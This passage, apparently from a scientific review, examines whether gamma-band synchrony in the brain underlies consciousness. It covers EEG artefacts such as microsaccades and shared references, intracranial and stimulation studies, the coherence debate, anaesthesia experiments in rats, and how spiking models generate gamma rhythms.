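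Many EEG studies had reported a rise in gamma power 200 to 300 milliseconds after an image appeared, and researchers widely took it as a sign of object recognition, attention or consciousness. Yuval-Greenberg, Tomer and colleagues (2008), in *Transient Induced Gamma-Band Response in EEG as a Manifestation of Miniature Saccades*, recorded EEG and eye movements together and found that the rise was tightly locked to the start of miniature saccades, or microsaccades, which are small jumps of the eyes. *Do Miniature Eye Movements Affect Neurofeedback Training Performance?* later confirmed that microsaccades increase scalp power at 30–90 Hz. Pascal Fries, a leading proponent of gamma synchrony, accepted the result in a commentary, *Finding Gamma* (2008), and questioned whether EEG could measure gamma synchronisation.

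An eye tracker can identify the affected trials. *A Brain-Computer-Interface for the Detection and Modulation of Gamma Band Activity* describes detecting the spikes with electrodes around the eyes instead. Researchers can then drop those trials or subtract the typical pattern of a spike. Dropping them loses a lot of data, because people in *Combining EEG and eye tracking* made an average of 1.07 microsaccades per trial while keeping their eyes on one point.

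It also removes real brain activity. Each microsaccade shifts the image on the retina, and the visual cortex responds. *Microsaccade-rhythmic modulation of neural synchronization and coding* reports that gamma synchrony in the visual areas V1 and V2 rises and falls with the microsaccade cycle, which repeats three to four times a second.

### One source, two electrodes

Electric fields spread through the head almost instantly. If a single area produces a 40 Hz rhythm, two electrodes can both record it, perhaps at different strengths. Their signals then peak together on every trial, which gives a PLV of 1 even though only one area is active.

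Some measures deal with this by ignoring synchrony without a time lag. One is the phase lag index, which Ping and colleagues list among the standard measures of connectivity. It compares how often electrode A is ahead of electrode B with how often B is ahead of A. The index is 1 if the same electrode always leads, and 0 if each leads equally often or neither ever leads. The table applies both measures to four trials.

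| What is happening | Phase differences | PLV | Phase lag index |
|---|---|---|---|
| One area reaches both electrodes | 0°, 0°, 0°, 0° | 1 | 0 |
| Two areas are synchronised without a lag | −10°, −5°, 5°, 10° | 0.99 | 0 |
| Two areas are synchronised a quarter of a cycle apart | 80°, 85°, 95°, 100° | 0.99 | 1 |

The phase lag index correctly rejects the single source, but it also rejects two areas that really are synchronised with no lag between them. This is a serious limitation when testing theories in which neurons represent one object by firing at the same moment. Distant areas could plausibly do this if, for example, a signal from the thalamus reached both at once. A low phase lag index therefore can't show that synchrony is absent.

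### A shared reference electrode

An EEG channel records the difference in voltage between an electrode and a reference. Suppose electrodes A and B detect nothing while the reference R picks up a 40 Hz rhythm. The two channels record A − R and B − R, which both equal −R, so they appear perfectly synchronised.

A less extreme case also produces false synchrony. If A, B and R pick up independent signals of equal power, R supplies half the power in each channel, and the correlation between the channels is 0.5.

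This error can combine with eye movements. Sedley and Cunningham (2013), in *Do cortical gamma oscillations promote or suppress perception?*, explain that a reference electrode on the nose picks up microsaccade spikes. Subtracting its signal adds those spikes to every channel, including those at the back of the head, where they look like activity in the visual cortex. Using the average of all electrodes as the reference can have the same effect. MEG avoids this error because it has no reference electrode.

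With intracranial electrodes, researchers often subtract each contact's signal from its neighbour's. This removes the shared reference R, because (A₁ − R) − (A₂ − R) = A₁ − A₂. It also removes any real rhythm that is equally strong and in step at both contacts.

### Responses locked to the stimulus

A flash or a word evokes a wave of activity at a fairly fixed delay. If the wave reaches the occipital and frontal lobes with the same timing on every trial, the PLV between them will be high even if neither lobe influences the other.

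One check is to pair the occipital signal from one trial with the frontal signal from another. The areas can't have interacted across separate trials, so any synchrony that remains must come from the timing of the stimulus. Researchers can also subtract the average response from each trial. However, this would remove any real interaction that happens at the same time and phase on every trial, and it would leave behind part of any response that varies in size or delay.

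A third option is to ignore the period just after the stimulus. Nicolas Brunet and Fries discarded the first 300 milliseconds in *Human visual cortical gamma reflects natural image structure*. This is sensible for studying a sustained rhythm, but it would have removed the burst that Melloni and colleagues reported in 2007 at 80 to 130 milliseconds.

### Gratings, noise and photographs

Even a perfect recording of gamma would not show whether people need it to see. Hermes, Miller and colleagues (2015), in *Stimulus Dependence of Gamma Oscillations in Human Visual Cortex*, tested this with two epilepsy patients who had electrodes on the surface of the visual cortex. The patients looked at gratings (patterns of regular stripes) and random noise patterns. To separate a true rhythm from a broadband rise in power, the researchers fitted a straight line with a bump to the plot of power against frequency.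 A higher line meant more broadband activity, and a bump between 30 and 80 Hz meant a gamma rhythm.

Gratings produced a gamma rhythm at 33 of 34 electrodes in the early visual areas V1, V2 and V3. Noise patterns produced one at only two electrodes, but they produced a broadband response at 28, so they were reaching the visual cortex. The patients could plainly see them.

One patient also judged whether each of 99 pictures showed a face or a house, and was right every time. Two electrodes covered the part of the early visual cortex that represents the centre of gaze. Neither showed a significant gamma rhythm for faces, and only one did for houses. The fusiform and parahippocampal gyri, which seem to be important for recognising faces and houses, showed no gamma rhythm. Hermes and colleagues concluded that gamma oscillations are not necessary for seeing.

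In 2019 Brunet and Fries reanalysed another set of recordings that Hermes's group had used, from one patient who saw 72 photographs of faces, houses, cars and body parts. They scored each photograph for structure, roughly its amount of sharp detail. Gamma was stronger for photographs with more structure (a rank correlation of 0.63), but high-frequency broadband activity was not. By combining gamma-band power from three sites, they could identify with more than 70 per cent accuracy which of two photographs the patient was viewing (chance was 50 per cent).

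Brunet and Fries argue that Hermes's group probably missed weak gamma rhythms. Each photograph appeared only five to seven times, and hospital recordings are noisy. A clinical electrode is several millimetres wide, so it may combine signals from groups of neurons whose differing rhythms partly cancel. Some photographs may also have had little detail in the area that the neurons under an electrode respond to. The seven that produced the least gamma all showed body parts, some of which filled only a fraction of the picture. In an earlier study of macaques, Brunet, Fries and others had found increased gamma power for all 65 natural images they tested.

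They also suggest that the patient may not have consciously seen every photograph, because he had to respond only when one appeared twice in a row. This doesn't explain the face and house experiment, in which the patient identified every picture correctly.

A further study by Hermes and others, *An image-computable model for the stimulus selectivity of gamma oscillations* (2019), showed three patients 86 greyscale patterns. It supports both sides in part. Gratings could raise gamma power by as much as 2,000 per cent, while patterns containing many orientations raised it little or not at all. A model based on the mix of orientations explained 75 per cent of the variation between patterns and predicted fairly weak gamma for most natural images. But even with a blank screen, the gamma estimate often varied by as much as 77 per cent, compared with 7 per cent for broadband activity, so a rise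 of 10 or 20 per cent could easily go unnoticed. The researchers accept that small oscillations might exist and have important functions.

The recordings show that the strength of gamma in early visual cortex is a poor measure of awareness. A grating and a noise pattern can be equally visible, yet the grating produces at least ten times as much gamma power. The recordings don't quite prove that gamma is unnecessary for seeing, because they can't exclude a weak rhythm. Brunet and Fries's result also ties gamma to the content of the image. Bartoli, Bosking and colleagues (2019), in *Functionally Distinct Gamma Range Activity Revealed by Stimulus Tuning*, found that the rhythm is stronger for red and orange as well as for gratings, and that responses to natural images reflect these features.

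The debate is less decisive for global gamma synchrony. Early visual cortex may supply information to consciousness without belonging to the network whose synchrony matters. Low power in one area also doesn't rule out synchrony between distant areas. In a letter about the first experiment, *Gamma oscillations in visual cortex* (2015), Hermes's group reported strong gamma coherence between sites for gratings but not for noise. Coherence is more relevant than power alone, but these sites were in visual cortex, not spread across the brain. A defender of global synchrony would still have to specify which areas carry the rhythm when somebody looks at noise and show that it occurs there.

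### When neural firing passes for a rhythm

Measuring total power between 30 and 80 Hz can make gamma rhythms seem more common than they are. In the 2019 study, noise patterns raised power in this range at two of three example electrodes, but the rise continued into higher frequencies and had no peak. It was a broadband response, which mostly reflects neurons firing more.

Mistaking this activity for a rhythm can make a rise in high-gamma power look like support for a theory about synchrony. Aru and colleagues found that 70–150 Hz power followed image quality more closely than awareness, and the same mistake can make this finding look like strong evidence against such a theory. Stockart and colleagues note that newer intracranial studies have focused mainly on high-gamma activity, so the problem affects much of the recent literature.

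The confusion can also affect measures of synchrony, because a narrow filter gives any signal a phase, even one without a rhythm. In the 2009 intracranial experiment with masked words, Gaillard and colleagues found more power at 50–100 Hz for visible words but no increase in phase synchrony. If the extra power came mostly from neurons firing without a common rhythm, distant areas may have had no gamma rhythms to synchronise. The result would still count against widespread gamma synchrony, but it wouldn't show that strong gamma rhythms were present and failed to synchronise.

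### Which findings are most exposed

Of the perception experiments, Rodriguez and colleagues' 1999 study of Mooney faces is the most vulnerable to errors from eye movements. Its first burst of synchrony came about a quarter of a second after the picture appeared, when the rate of microsaccades rebounds, and upright and upside-down faces may prompt different eye movements. An electrical spike from the eyes that reached many electrodes could have looked like long-distance synchrony. Muscle activity could also have contaminated the burst at the button press.

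The 2007 masked-word result is harder to attribute to muscles or eyes, because the burst came before the rebound in microsaccades and gamma power didn't rise significantly. But a response locked to the word could have aligned the phases at many electrodes without adding much power, and a single source or a shared reference could have spread that alignment across the scalp. Subtracting trials with only a mask doesn't rule this out, because the visible word evokes its own response.

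Doesburg and colleagues estimated the sources of their rivalry signals, which reduces the mixing between electrodes but doesn't eliminate it. The bursts they recorded also came shortly before a movement and included a rise in power, so eye and muscle activity remain possible causes. Muscle activity is the main concern for the scalp studies of meditators and of patients with brain injuries.

MEG results, including Perry's and part of the Cogitate study, avoid the reference problem, but muscle activity and the spread of signals from one source can still affect them.

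Intracranial recordings avoid most muscle activity, although *Non-invasive detection of high gamma band activity during motor imagery* notes that eye muscles can contaminate electrodes near the tip of the temporal lobe. Gratings therefore do produce a local gamma rhythm in visual cortex, and the local synchrony that Fries and colleagues found there in cats during rivalry is probably real too.

The strongest intracranial evidence for long-distance synchrony is the beta synchrony that Gaillard and colleagues found for visible words. It appeared between hemispheres, where a single source is unlikely to reach both electrodes. But visible words also evoke larger stimulus-locked responses, which could inflate the measured synchrony.

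Most of these errors create false synchrony, so they cast more doubt on the positive scalp findings than on the failures to find gamma synchrony inside the skull. The bigger concerns for those failures are sparse electrodes and corrections that remove real synchrony.

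## Experiments that change the rhythm: cause, consequence or by-product

Even a perfect correlation between gamma synchrony and seeing a word would not show whether the synchrony was a prerequisite, a constituent or a consequence of the experience, or whether the two had a common cause. Any of these relations could produce the same recordings.

Timing helps a little, because a consequence can't precede its cause. But nobody can independently measure when an experience begins. People can report it only afterwards, and the report takes several tenths of a second. A burst of synchrony 100 milliseconds after a word appears might come before the experience or coincide with its start.

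### What an intervention would have to show

Experimenters can learn more by changing either the synchrony or the experience and observing what happens to the other. The four relations predict different results.

| If synchrony is a... | Preventing synchrony | Producing synchrony alone | Changing experience by another route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prerequisite | Experience does not begin | No experience if other conditions are missing | Synchrony may stay the same |
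| Constituent | Experience stops or changes | Experience only if synchrony is all it consists of | Synchrony changes if that part of the experience changes |
| Consequence | Experience stays the same | Experience stays the same | Synchrony changes |
| Result of a common cause | Experience stays the same | Experience stays the same | Synchrony changes only if the route affects the shared cause |

Prerequisites of consciousness are hard to separate from its constituents, even with experiments that change the rhythm. If the brain's blood supply stops, consciousness disappears within seconds, yet blood flow is not part of an experience. An experimenter could stop the synchrony halfway through an experience. If the experience continued, synchrony would be at most necessary to start it. If the experience ended, synchrony could be a constituent or a condition that must hold throughout, like blood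 flow.

The intervention also has to change little besides synchrony. A drug or an electric current that disrupts synchrony may also change how much neurons fire, and that change could be what alters the experience.

### Does synchrony carry signals, or do signals create synchrony?

Synchrony is more likely to be a cause of experience if it affects how the brain works. Pascal Fries's hypothesis of communication through coherence, set out in *Rhythms for Cognition* (2015), describes one such effect. In each gamma cycle, neurons are excited briefly and then inhibited for longer, so signals from another area have most effect if they arrive during the brief period of excitation.

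Suppose neurons in area B are easy to excite for 5 milliseconds of every 20-millisecond cycle. Only a quarter of the spikes from area A would arrive in those 5 milliseconds if their timing were random, but all of them would if A were synchronized with B. Synchrony could therefore make A's signals up to four times as effective without A firing more.

Fries uses this mechanism to explain attention. When two groups of neurons represent different objects and send signals to the same area, the group for the attended object has a stronger and faster gamma rhythm. This rhythm pulls the receiving neurons into step, so they become excitable just as that group's signals arrive. Signals about the other object tend to arrive when the receiving neurons are inhibited. Fries also proposes that gamma mostly carries signals from lower to higher areas, while slower rhythms of 8–20 Hz carry influences in the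 opposite direction.

If Fries is right, synchrony could be a prerequisite of awareness, because it would help determine which signals reach later areas. But it need not be part of the experience itself, which might consist in what the receiving neurons do once the signals arrive. There is also little direct proof of the mechanism, and *Attentional selection and communication through coherence* (2024) describes the supporting evidence as circumstantial.

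In 2021 Marius Schneider, Martin Vinck and colleagues argued that the hypothesis reverses cause and effect. The Max Planck Society's *Coherence turned upside down* (2022) summarises their reasoning. When neurons in area A send spikes to area B, the spikes produce synaptic currents in B. An electrode there detects those currents along with B's own activity, so part of B's signal is a delayed copy of A's. This makes the two signals coherent even if the spikes do not change how the neurons in B fire.

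Dowdall, Schneider and Vinck (2023), in *Attentional modulation of inter-areal coherence explained by frequency shifts*, derive the size of this effect. At a given frequency, let A's signal have power P_A. Area B receives w times A's signal, where w is the strength of the connection, plus independent activity with power P_N. The powers of independent signals add, so B's total power is w²P_A + P_N. The cross-spectrum, which measures what the two signals share, has size wP_A. Squared coherence is the square of the cross-spectrum divided by the product of the two powers:

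C² = (wP_A)² / [P_A(w²P_A + P_N)] = w²P_A / (w²P_A + P_N)

The transmission delay doesn't appear in the result because a constant delay shifts the phase by the same amount every time.

If w is 0.3 and A's power, P_A, is 10 times the independent power in B, P_N, then w²P_A is 0.9 times P_N, and squared coherence is 0.9/1.9, or 0.47. If A's power quadruples while the connection and B's receptiveness stay the same, squared coherence rises to 3.6/4.6, or 0.78.

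In this example B's power also rises, so a researcher might notice that something other than the coupling has changed. But if B's independent activity halves, squared coherence rises from 0.47 to 0.64 while B's total power falls. Something similar could have happened in the 2009 masked-word experiment, in which beta synchrony rose as beta power fell.

A change in frequency can have the same effect. In studies of monkeys, attention increased gamma coherence between the visual areas V1 and V4 without changing gamma power. This seemed to favour Fries's hypothesis, but attention also made V1's rhythm faster. Suppose B has its own rhythm at 60 Hz, and A's rhythm moves from 60 to 70 Hz without changing in strength. If B's independent activity is only 0.4 times as strong at 70 Hz as at 60 Hz, squared coherence at A's peak rises from 0.47 to 0.9/1.3, or 0.69.

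Dowdall and colleagues simulated such shifts with two kinds of receiver. A resonator responds best to inputs near its own frequency, while an integrator adds up its inputs and weakens fast ones. As A's frequency moved away from B's, coherence fell if B was a resonator and rose if it was an integrator. Only the integrator matched the attention studies, in which coherence rose even though the rhythms of V1 and V4 became less alike.

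They suggest multiplying squared coherence by B's power, which gives the power in B that A's signal explains. In the example with quadrupled power, this explained power rises from 0.9 P_N to 3.6 P_N. Dividing it by A's power gives 0.09, or w², both times, correctly showing that the connection stayed the same.

The formula proves that coherence can arise without any gating of signals, but it doesn't rule out that their timing sometimes matters. It assumes that A influences B but not the reverse, and that the signals simply add. Schneider and colleagues supported it with experiments on mice and macaques, including some that used light to control neurons. They concluded that incoming synaptic currents explain coherence better than neurons in B firing in step with A. Their account still allows some neurons to fire in step, and allows this to have some effect.

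*Hierarchical neural circuit theory of normalization and inter-areal communication*, a recent proposal, attributes both coherence and communication to normalisation, in which the activity of surrounding neurons limits how strongly each neuron responds. According to the theory, normalisation creates a resonance, and both coherence and communication are strongest at the resonant frequency. Coherence would then be a good sign of communication but would not make it possible.

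On the rival account, the extra synchrony during conscious perception could be a by-product. A visible word may activate visual cortex more strongly or for longer than a hidden one. Signals from visual cortex would then make up more of the activity in the frontal lobe, and synchrony between the two areas would rise even if this contributed nothing to the experience.

### Passing a current through the scalp

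Transcranial alternating current stimulation (tACS) uses electrodes on the scalp to apply a weak current that reverses direction many times a second. Experimenters use it to try to strengthen a rhythm or change the timing of activity between brain areas.

*Selective Modulation of Interhemispheric Functional Connectivity by HD-tACS Shapes Perception* (Helfrich, Knepper and colleagues, 2014) reports the most direct human test of long-range gamma synchrony. Fourteen people watched two dots at opposite corners of an imaginary square jump to the other two corners and back. The dots appear to move either up and down or from side to side, and perception switches spontaneously between the two. Sideways movement crosses the middle of the visual field, so the brain has to combine information from both hemispheres.

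Without stimulation, gamma coherence between the visual areas of the two hemispheres was 9.5 per cent higher when people saw sideways movement, but gamma power did not differ significantly. Helfrich and colleagues then stimulated both hemispheres at 40 Hz for 20 minutes. On one day the currents rose and fell together (in phase), and on another they were half a cycle apart (anti-phase).

People saw sideways movement about 49 per cent of the time without stimulation. This rose by 1.4 per cent with in-phase stimulation and fell by 1.5 per cent with anti-phase stimulation. The difference between the two was statistically significant but amounted to less than two seconds per minute of viewing. Coherence rose by 0.07 with in-phase stimulation and fell by 0.03 with anti-phase stimulation, again without a significant change in gamma power. People whose coherence changed more tended to show a larger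 change in perception.

This is better evidence than a correlation because the experimenters chose the timing of the currents, and perception changed in the direction they had predicted. The control measurements make eye movements an unlikely explanation. But the current obscured the brain's own signal near 40 Hz, so Helfrich and colleagues had to discard 36 to 45 Hz and measure coherence at higher frequencies. The anti-phase current also spread through more of the brain than the in-phase current, so timing was not the only difference between them.

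A similar experiment by Daniel Strüber and colleagues gave partly conflicting results. According to *Transcranial alternating current stimulation*, a review, anti-phase stimulation at 40 Hz again reduced perceived sideways movement, but in-phase stimulation and stimulation at 6 Hz had no effect. Gamma coherence between the hemispheres increased after anti-phase stimulation, whereas Helfrich and colleagues found a decrease. *Binding Mechanisms in Visual Perception and Their Link With Neural Oscillations* explains that Strüber's in-phase current reached a different part of the visual cortex, which may be why it didn't affect perception.

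The opposite changes in coherence are harder to explain. As *No Evidence for Phase-Specific Effects of 40 Hz HD–tACS* points out, coherence, like the PLV, can be high even when two areas are half a cycle apart, so successful anti-phase stimulation could increase it. If the stimulation still makes sideways movement harder to see, the important factor may be whether the areas peak together. This could fit theories that rely on neurons firing at the same moment, but it would be a problem for a theory that predicts experience from the amount of phase synchrony.

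The effect also hasn't appeared reliably in other tasks. In the same 2018 paper, in-phase and anti-phase stimulation at 40 Hz did not differ in their effects on how well people tracked several moving objects. In *Intrinsic 40Hz-phase asymmetries predict tACS effects during conscious auditory perception* (2019), Meier, Nolte and colleagues gave 26 people anti-phase stimulation while playing a different sound to each ear. The effects depended on the timing of each person's own 40 Hz activity, which may help explain why results vary between studies.

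All these participants were conscious throughout, and the stimulation affected at most what they perceived. *Investigating the role of beta and gamma tACS in visual processing* (Ilksoy, de la Fuente and colleagues, 2026) tested whether stimulation changes how often people see something at all. Thirty-one people each had one session at 40 Hz, one at 20 Hz and one with sham stimulation, in which the current stopped after the first few seconds. In each trial, a numeral appeared briefly, followed 17 to 83 milliseconds later by a mask. People judged whether the numeral was larger or smaller than 5, then said whether they had seen it.

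Neither 20 Hz nor 40 Hz stimulation significantly changed how often people said they had seen the numeral (p = 0.7). Stimulation at 40 Hz did not significantly affect the accuracy of their judgements. Stimulation at 20 Hz multiplied the odds of a correct judgement by 0.84, which would lower someone's accuracy from 75 to about 72 per cent. However, people felt more tingling, burning and flickering at 20 Hz, which may have distracted them.

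The lack of an effect at 40 Hz would count against the gamma hypothesis only if the stimulation had changed the brain's gamma activity, and there is no sign that it did. Power at 40 Hz was not significantly higher after stimulation. An equipment failure limited the EEG to 17 people, and Ilksoy and colleagues recorded it before and after stimulation, not during it. They measured power at eight electrodes, not synchrony between areas. The experiment therefore shows that this treatment didn't affect awareness, but it provides very little evidence about gamma's role in awareness.

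The current may have been too weak. Ilksoy and colleagues cite an estimate that a peak current of 1 milliampere, the strength they used, changes a neuron's voltage by only 0.1 to 0.2 millivolts. A resting neuron would need a change roughly a hundred times larger to fire. A weak current can still alter the timing of neurons that are already close to firing, but it also stimulates nerves in the skin, which could affect both the EEG and people's performance.

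### Controlling neurons with light

Optogenetics gives experimenters much more control. They use a virus to insert a gene for a light-sensitive protein into one type of neuron, then switch those neurons on or off with light from an optical fibre. To control gamma, they usually target parvalbumin cells, fast-firing inhibitory neurons that help set the rhythm.

In *Gamma oscillations in somatosensory cortex recruit prefrontal and descending serotonergic pathways*, researchers flashed light at 40 Hz to drive parvalbumin cells in the part of the mouse cortex that responds to touch on the hind paw. Gamma activity there roughly doubled, and the mice became hypersensitive to touch. Driving a gamma rhythm can therefore change how an animal responds to a stimulus. But the result doesn't show that synchrony between areas caused the hypersensitivity, because the researchers drove the rhythm in one area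 and also changed the activity of the cells that produced it.

Experiments on how mice learn new rules come closer to testing long-range synchrony. A mouse learns, for example, that one texture marks the bowl containing food, and then the experimenter changes the rule so that an odour marks it. *Long-range inhibition synchronizes and updates prefrontal task activity* (2023) reports that when mice make errors after a rule change, parvalbumin cells in the left and right prefrontal cortex become more synchronised at gamma frequencies. Some of these cells send fibres to the opposite hemisphere. When the researchers used light to silence the ends of these fibres, the mice had difficulty adapting to the new rule.

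Hagopian, Phensy and colleagues (2026), in *Smells like γ-synchrony*, studied synchrony between the prefrontal cortex and the insula. In-phase gamma synchrony between parvalbumin cells in the two areas rose when mice switched from following a texture to following an odour. Disrupting the synchrony with light impaired this switch but not the switch from odour to texture, so the disruption did not just make the mice worse at learning in general.

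These results support Fries's hypothesis more than the hypothesis about consciousness. They suggest that gamma synchrony between areas helps animals to use certain information. But a mouse that keeps following the texture may still smell the odour perfectly well. Silencing inhibitory fibres, as the 2023 experiment did, also removes their inhibition, which can change how much the receiving cells fire as well as when.

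### Waking rats under anaesthesia

Another approach is to change the level of consciousness and see whether gamma synchrony changes with it. Recordings during ordinary anaesthesia can't separate the effects of losing consciousness from the drug's other effects, because the two normally occur together. A group at the University of Michigan found a way to separate them in rats.

*Level of Consciousness Is Dissociable from Electroencephalographic Measures of Cortical Connectivity* (Pal, Li and colleagues, 2020) reports an experiment on rats anaesthetised with sevoflurane gas. While the rats were still breathing the gas, the researchers delivered carbachol, a drug that imitates the brain chemical acetylcholine, to a small area of the cortex. All the rats given carbachol in the prefrontal cortex regained the reflex that turns them upright or clearly tried to right themselves, and some moved around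 freely. None woke when the drug was delivered to the parietal cortex.

The table gives the average coherence between five recording sites at the front and back of the cortex.

| Carbachol site | Frequency range | Awake, before gas | Gas alone | Gas and carbachol | Awake, after gas |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prefrontal (rats woke) | 25–55 Hz | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.29 |
| Prefrontal (rats woke) | 85–125 Hz | 0.49 | 0.29 | 0.30 | 0.45 |
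| Prefrontal (rats woke) | 125–155 Hz | 0.49 | 0.37 | 0.38 | 0.52 |
| Parietal (rats did not wake) | 25–55 Hz | 0.26 | 0.20 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| Parietal (rats did not wake) | 85–125 Hz | 0.55 | 0.22 | 0.24 | 0.49 |
| Parietal (rats did not wake) | 125–155 Hz | 0.60 | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.59 |

Prefrontal carbachol restored waking behaviour in animals under sevoflurane, but gamma coherence remained as low as under the gas alone. It rose only after the researchers turned off the gas. The loss of coherence therefore seems to be an effect of the drug that can persist in an awake animal.

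Two of the three frequency ranges lie above 85 Hz, where the signal mostly follows local firing, so the 25–55 Hz range is the most relevant to the hypothesis. In the parietal group, coherence in this range was 0.20 under the gas and still only 0.21 after the gas was turned off and the rats woke. This is a second case in which waking and low-gamma coherence did not change together, this time without carbachol, although some of the gas may have remained in the brain.

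Pal and colleagues also found that carbachol reduced slow waves and made the EEG more complex in both groups, whether or not the rats woke. Noradrenaline had broadly similar effects on the EEG but woke no rats. A wake-like EEG is therefore not enough to produce waking behaviour, and high gamma coherence does not seem necessary for it.

However, a rat could show waking behaviour, such as turning itself upright, while having little or no experience. Pal and colleagues accept that low connectivity might still impair the content of consciousness. The coherence values are averages over five minutes, so they could hide short bursts of synchrony. Even so, if the moving rats were conscious, the level claim can't require the amount of sustained gamma coherence normally found in an awake brain.

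An earlier paper from the same laboratory, *Accelerated Recovery of Consciousness after General Anesthesia* (2017), seemed to support the opposite conclusion because it linked faster recovery to stronger high-gamma connectivity. But waking and connectivity may both return as the brain recovers from the drug, without one causing the other. *Local orchestration of distributed functional patterns supporting loss and restoration of consciousness* leaves the same uncertainty. Electrical stimulation of the thalamus restored both arousal and widespread patterns of brain activity in anaesthetised monkeys, so the experiment doesn't show whether an animal can have one without the other.

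### Flickering light

A light that flashes 40 times a second is a simple way to produce 40 Hz activity in the brain. Interest in it grew after 2016, when Li-Huei Tsai's group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology reported that an hour of this flicker reduced the level in the visual cortex of mice of amyloid, a protein that builds up in Alzheimer's disease. Later studies of mice and of epilepsy patients with implanted electrodes reported responses to flicker beyond the sensory cortex, including in the hippocampus and prefrontal cortex.

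In 2023 György Buzsáki's group at New York University failed to replicate the main findings in two strains of mice. Flicker did not engage the brain's own gamma rhythms in the visual cortex, the entorhinal cortex or the hippocampus. Neurons in the hippocampus responded only weakly, and amyloid did not reliably fall. Clinical trials in people with Alzheimer's disease are unlikely to show how flicker affects consciousness, because they mainly measure memory, everyday functioning and brain shrinkage.

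Part of the disagreement is about what counts as entrainment. Each flash evokes a response in the visual cortex, and 40 responses a second show up as a peak at 40 Hz, even if the circuits that normally generate gamma are unaffected. Flicker can therefore produce measurable long-range synchrony, as other stimulus-locked responses can, but this synchrony is not enough to establish that the areas have begun to interact as they do in ordinary perception.

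Peter Godfrey-Smith thinks that large-scale electrical rhythms, together with the connections between neurons, may be essential to experience. The philosopher Ned Block objects that electric lights constantly expose people to flicker that might affect these rhythms. If the rhythms matter so much, it is puzzling that the flicker has no obvious effect on experience. Godfrey-Smith (2023) reports this objection in *Nervous Systems, Functionalism, and Artificial Minds* and concedes that it is a good question.

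One answer is that most everyday flicker has the wrong frequency. Lamps on mains electricity typically flicker at twice the supply frequency, at 100 or 120 Hz, which is above the range that most synchrony theories concern. But this doesn't explain why a light flashing at 40 Hz in a laboratory leaves people's experience largely normal, apart from the flicker itself. A defender of global gamma synchrony could reply that the brain's response to the light stays mostly in the visual cortex and doesn't change the timing between distant areas.

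That reply works best if Buzsáki's group is right. If 40 Hz flicker does synchronise the visual cortex with the hippocampus and the prefrontal cortex, Block's objection becomes stronger, because people would have unusual long-range gamma synchrony without an obviously unusual experience. The defender would then have to explain why synchrony imposed by a light differs from synchrony the brain generates. Researchers could test this by recording from distant areas during flicker and asking people in detail what they experience.

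### The experiment nobody has done

No experiment has yet selectively changed long-range gamma synchrony, kept firing rates fixed, and tested whether experience changed. Helfrich and colleagues altered the timing between hemispheres in people but could not measure the firing of individual neurons. The optogenetic experiments changed the activity of particular cells in mice, which cannot describe their experience. Pal and colleagues changed wakefulness while synchrony stayed low. Their experiment tests whether waking requires synchrony, but not what synchrony does when it is present.

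A better experiment might use light to drive two distant brain areas in a monkey trained to report whether it has seen a faint image. In one condition, both areas would receive 41.5 pulses a second with a constant delay between them. In the other, one area would receive 40 pulses a second and the other 43, so the timing between them would drift through a full cycle three times a second. Each area would have a strong gamma rhythm in both conditions, and the total number of pulses would be the same, but only the first condition would keep the areas synchronised. The experimenters would also need to record from many neurons to check that firing rates matched.

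The choice of which firing rates to match affects what the experiment can test. According to the communication-through-coherence hypothesis, synchrony works by making the receiving neurons respond more strongly. Holding their firing fixed would remove the effect the hypothesis predicts, so a fair test would match only the firing of the sending area. The identity claim makes a stronger prediction. If consciousness consists in the synchrony itself, changing the synchrony should change the experience even when every neuron fires as many spikes as before.

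## How spiking neurons produce gamma, and how models reproduce it

In a computer model, a researcher can shift the timing between two areas, count every spike, and confirm that firing rates stayed the same, which nobody has managed in a brain. We can learn about brains from the result only if the model's rhythm arises the way the brain's does and the computer's arithmetic doesn't itself create or destroy synchrony.

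### A neuron in one equation

Many large models use the leaky integrate-and-fire neuron, which ignores the shape of a spike and keeps only its timing. Morrison, Straube and colleagues (2007), in *Exact Subthreshold Integration with Continuous Spike Times in Discrete-Time Neural Network Simulations*, write it as

dV/dt = −V/τ + I/C

V is the cell's voltage above its resting level, I is the current flowing in, and C is the capacitance, the charge the membrane stores per volt. The time constant τ sets how fast the voltage leaks away. Without input, V falls to about 37 per cent of its starting value after a time τ. When V reaches a threshold, the model records a spike, sets V back to zero and holds it there for a short refractory period.

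Morrison and colleagues use a time constant of 10 milliseconds, a capacitance of 250 picofarads, a threshold of 20 millivolts and a refractory period of 2 milliseconds. Under a constant current, V climbs toward Iτ/C. At 500 picoamperes, this limit is 20 millivolts, so V never quite reaches the threshold and the neuron doesn't fire. At 575 picoamperes, the limit is 23 millivolts, and V crosses the threshold after 10 × ln(23/3), or 20.4 milliseconds. With the refractory period added, the neuron fires every 22.4 milliseconds, about 45 times a second.

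A thousand of these neurons with slightly different currents would all fire at gamma rates, but their spikes would be scattered in time, so an electrode would detect almost no rhythm. Inhibition is the main mechanism that synchronizes spikes in the cortex.

### One cycle of gamma

Modellers have two standard circuits for producing gamma. In one, pyramidal–interneuron gamma (PING), excitatory pyramidal cells drive inhibitory cells, which then silence the pyramidal cells. A cycle begins when some of the pyramidal cells fire. The inhibitory cells fire in response about 5 milliseconds later, according to *Mechanisms of Gamma Oscillations* (Buzsáki and Wang, 2012). Their signals open GABA-A receptors, channels that hold down the pyramidal cells' voltage and so stop even those that had not yet fired. The inhibition fades in all the pyramidal cells together, so they recover at about the same time.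 The most strongly driven ones then fire, and the next cycle begins.

Inhibition takes most of the cycle to fade. If it decays exponentially with a time constant of 9 milliseconds, and the pyramidal cells can fire again once it has dropped to a tenth of its peak, the wait is 9 × ln 10, or 20.7 milliseconds. Another 4 milliseconds for the inhibitory cells to respond brings the cycle to about 25 milliseconds, or 40 Hz. Doubling the decay constant would slow the rhythm to about 22 Hz. With the original constant, a stronger drive that let the cells fire when inhibition was still at a fifth of its peak would speed the rhythm up to about 54 Hz.

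Sources differ on how much of the 25 milliseconds comes from inhibition alone. *Human Neocortical Neurosolver (HNN), a new software tool*, which describes a model for interpreting EEG and MEG, puts the decay constant of inhibition at about 25 milliseconds. *Membrane Properties and the Balance between Excitation and Inhibition Control Gamma-Frequency Oscillations* cites values of 4 to 12 milliseconds. It also reports that the membranes of pyramidal cells in quiet brain slices had a time constant of about 29 milliseconds, so a cell's voltage could still be recovering after the inhibition had ended. One suggestion is that open inhibitory channels make the membrane leakier, and therefore quicker to respond, while the rhythm is running. The period probably depends on the inhibition, the membrane and the strength of the drive together.

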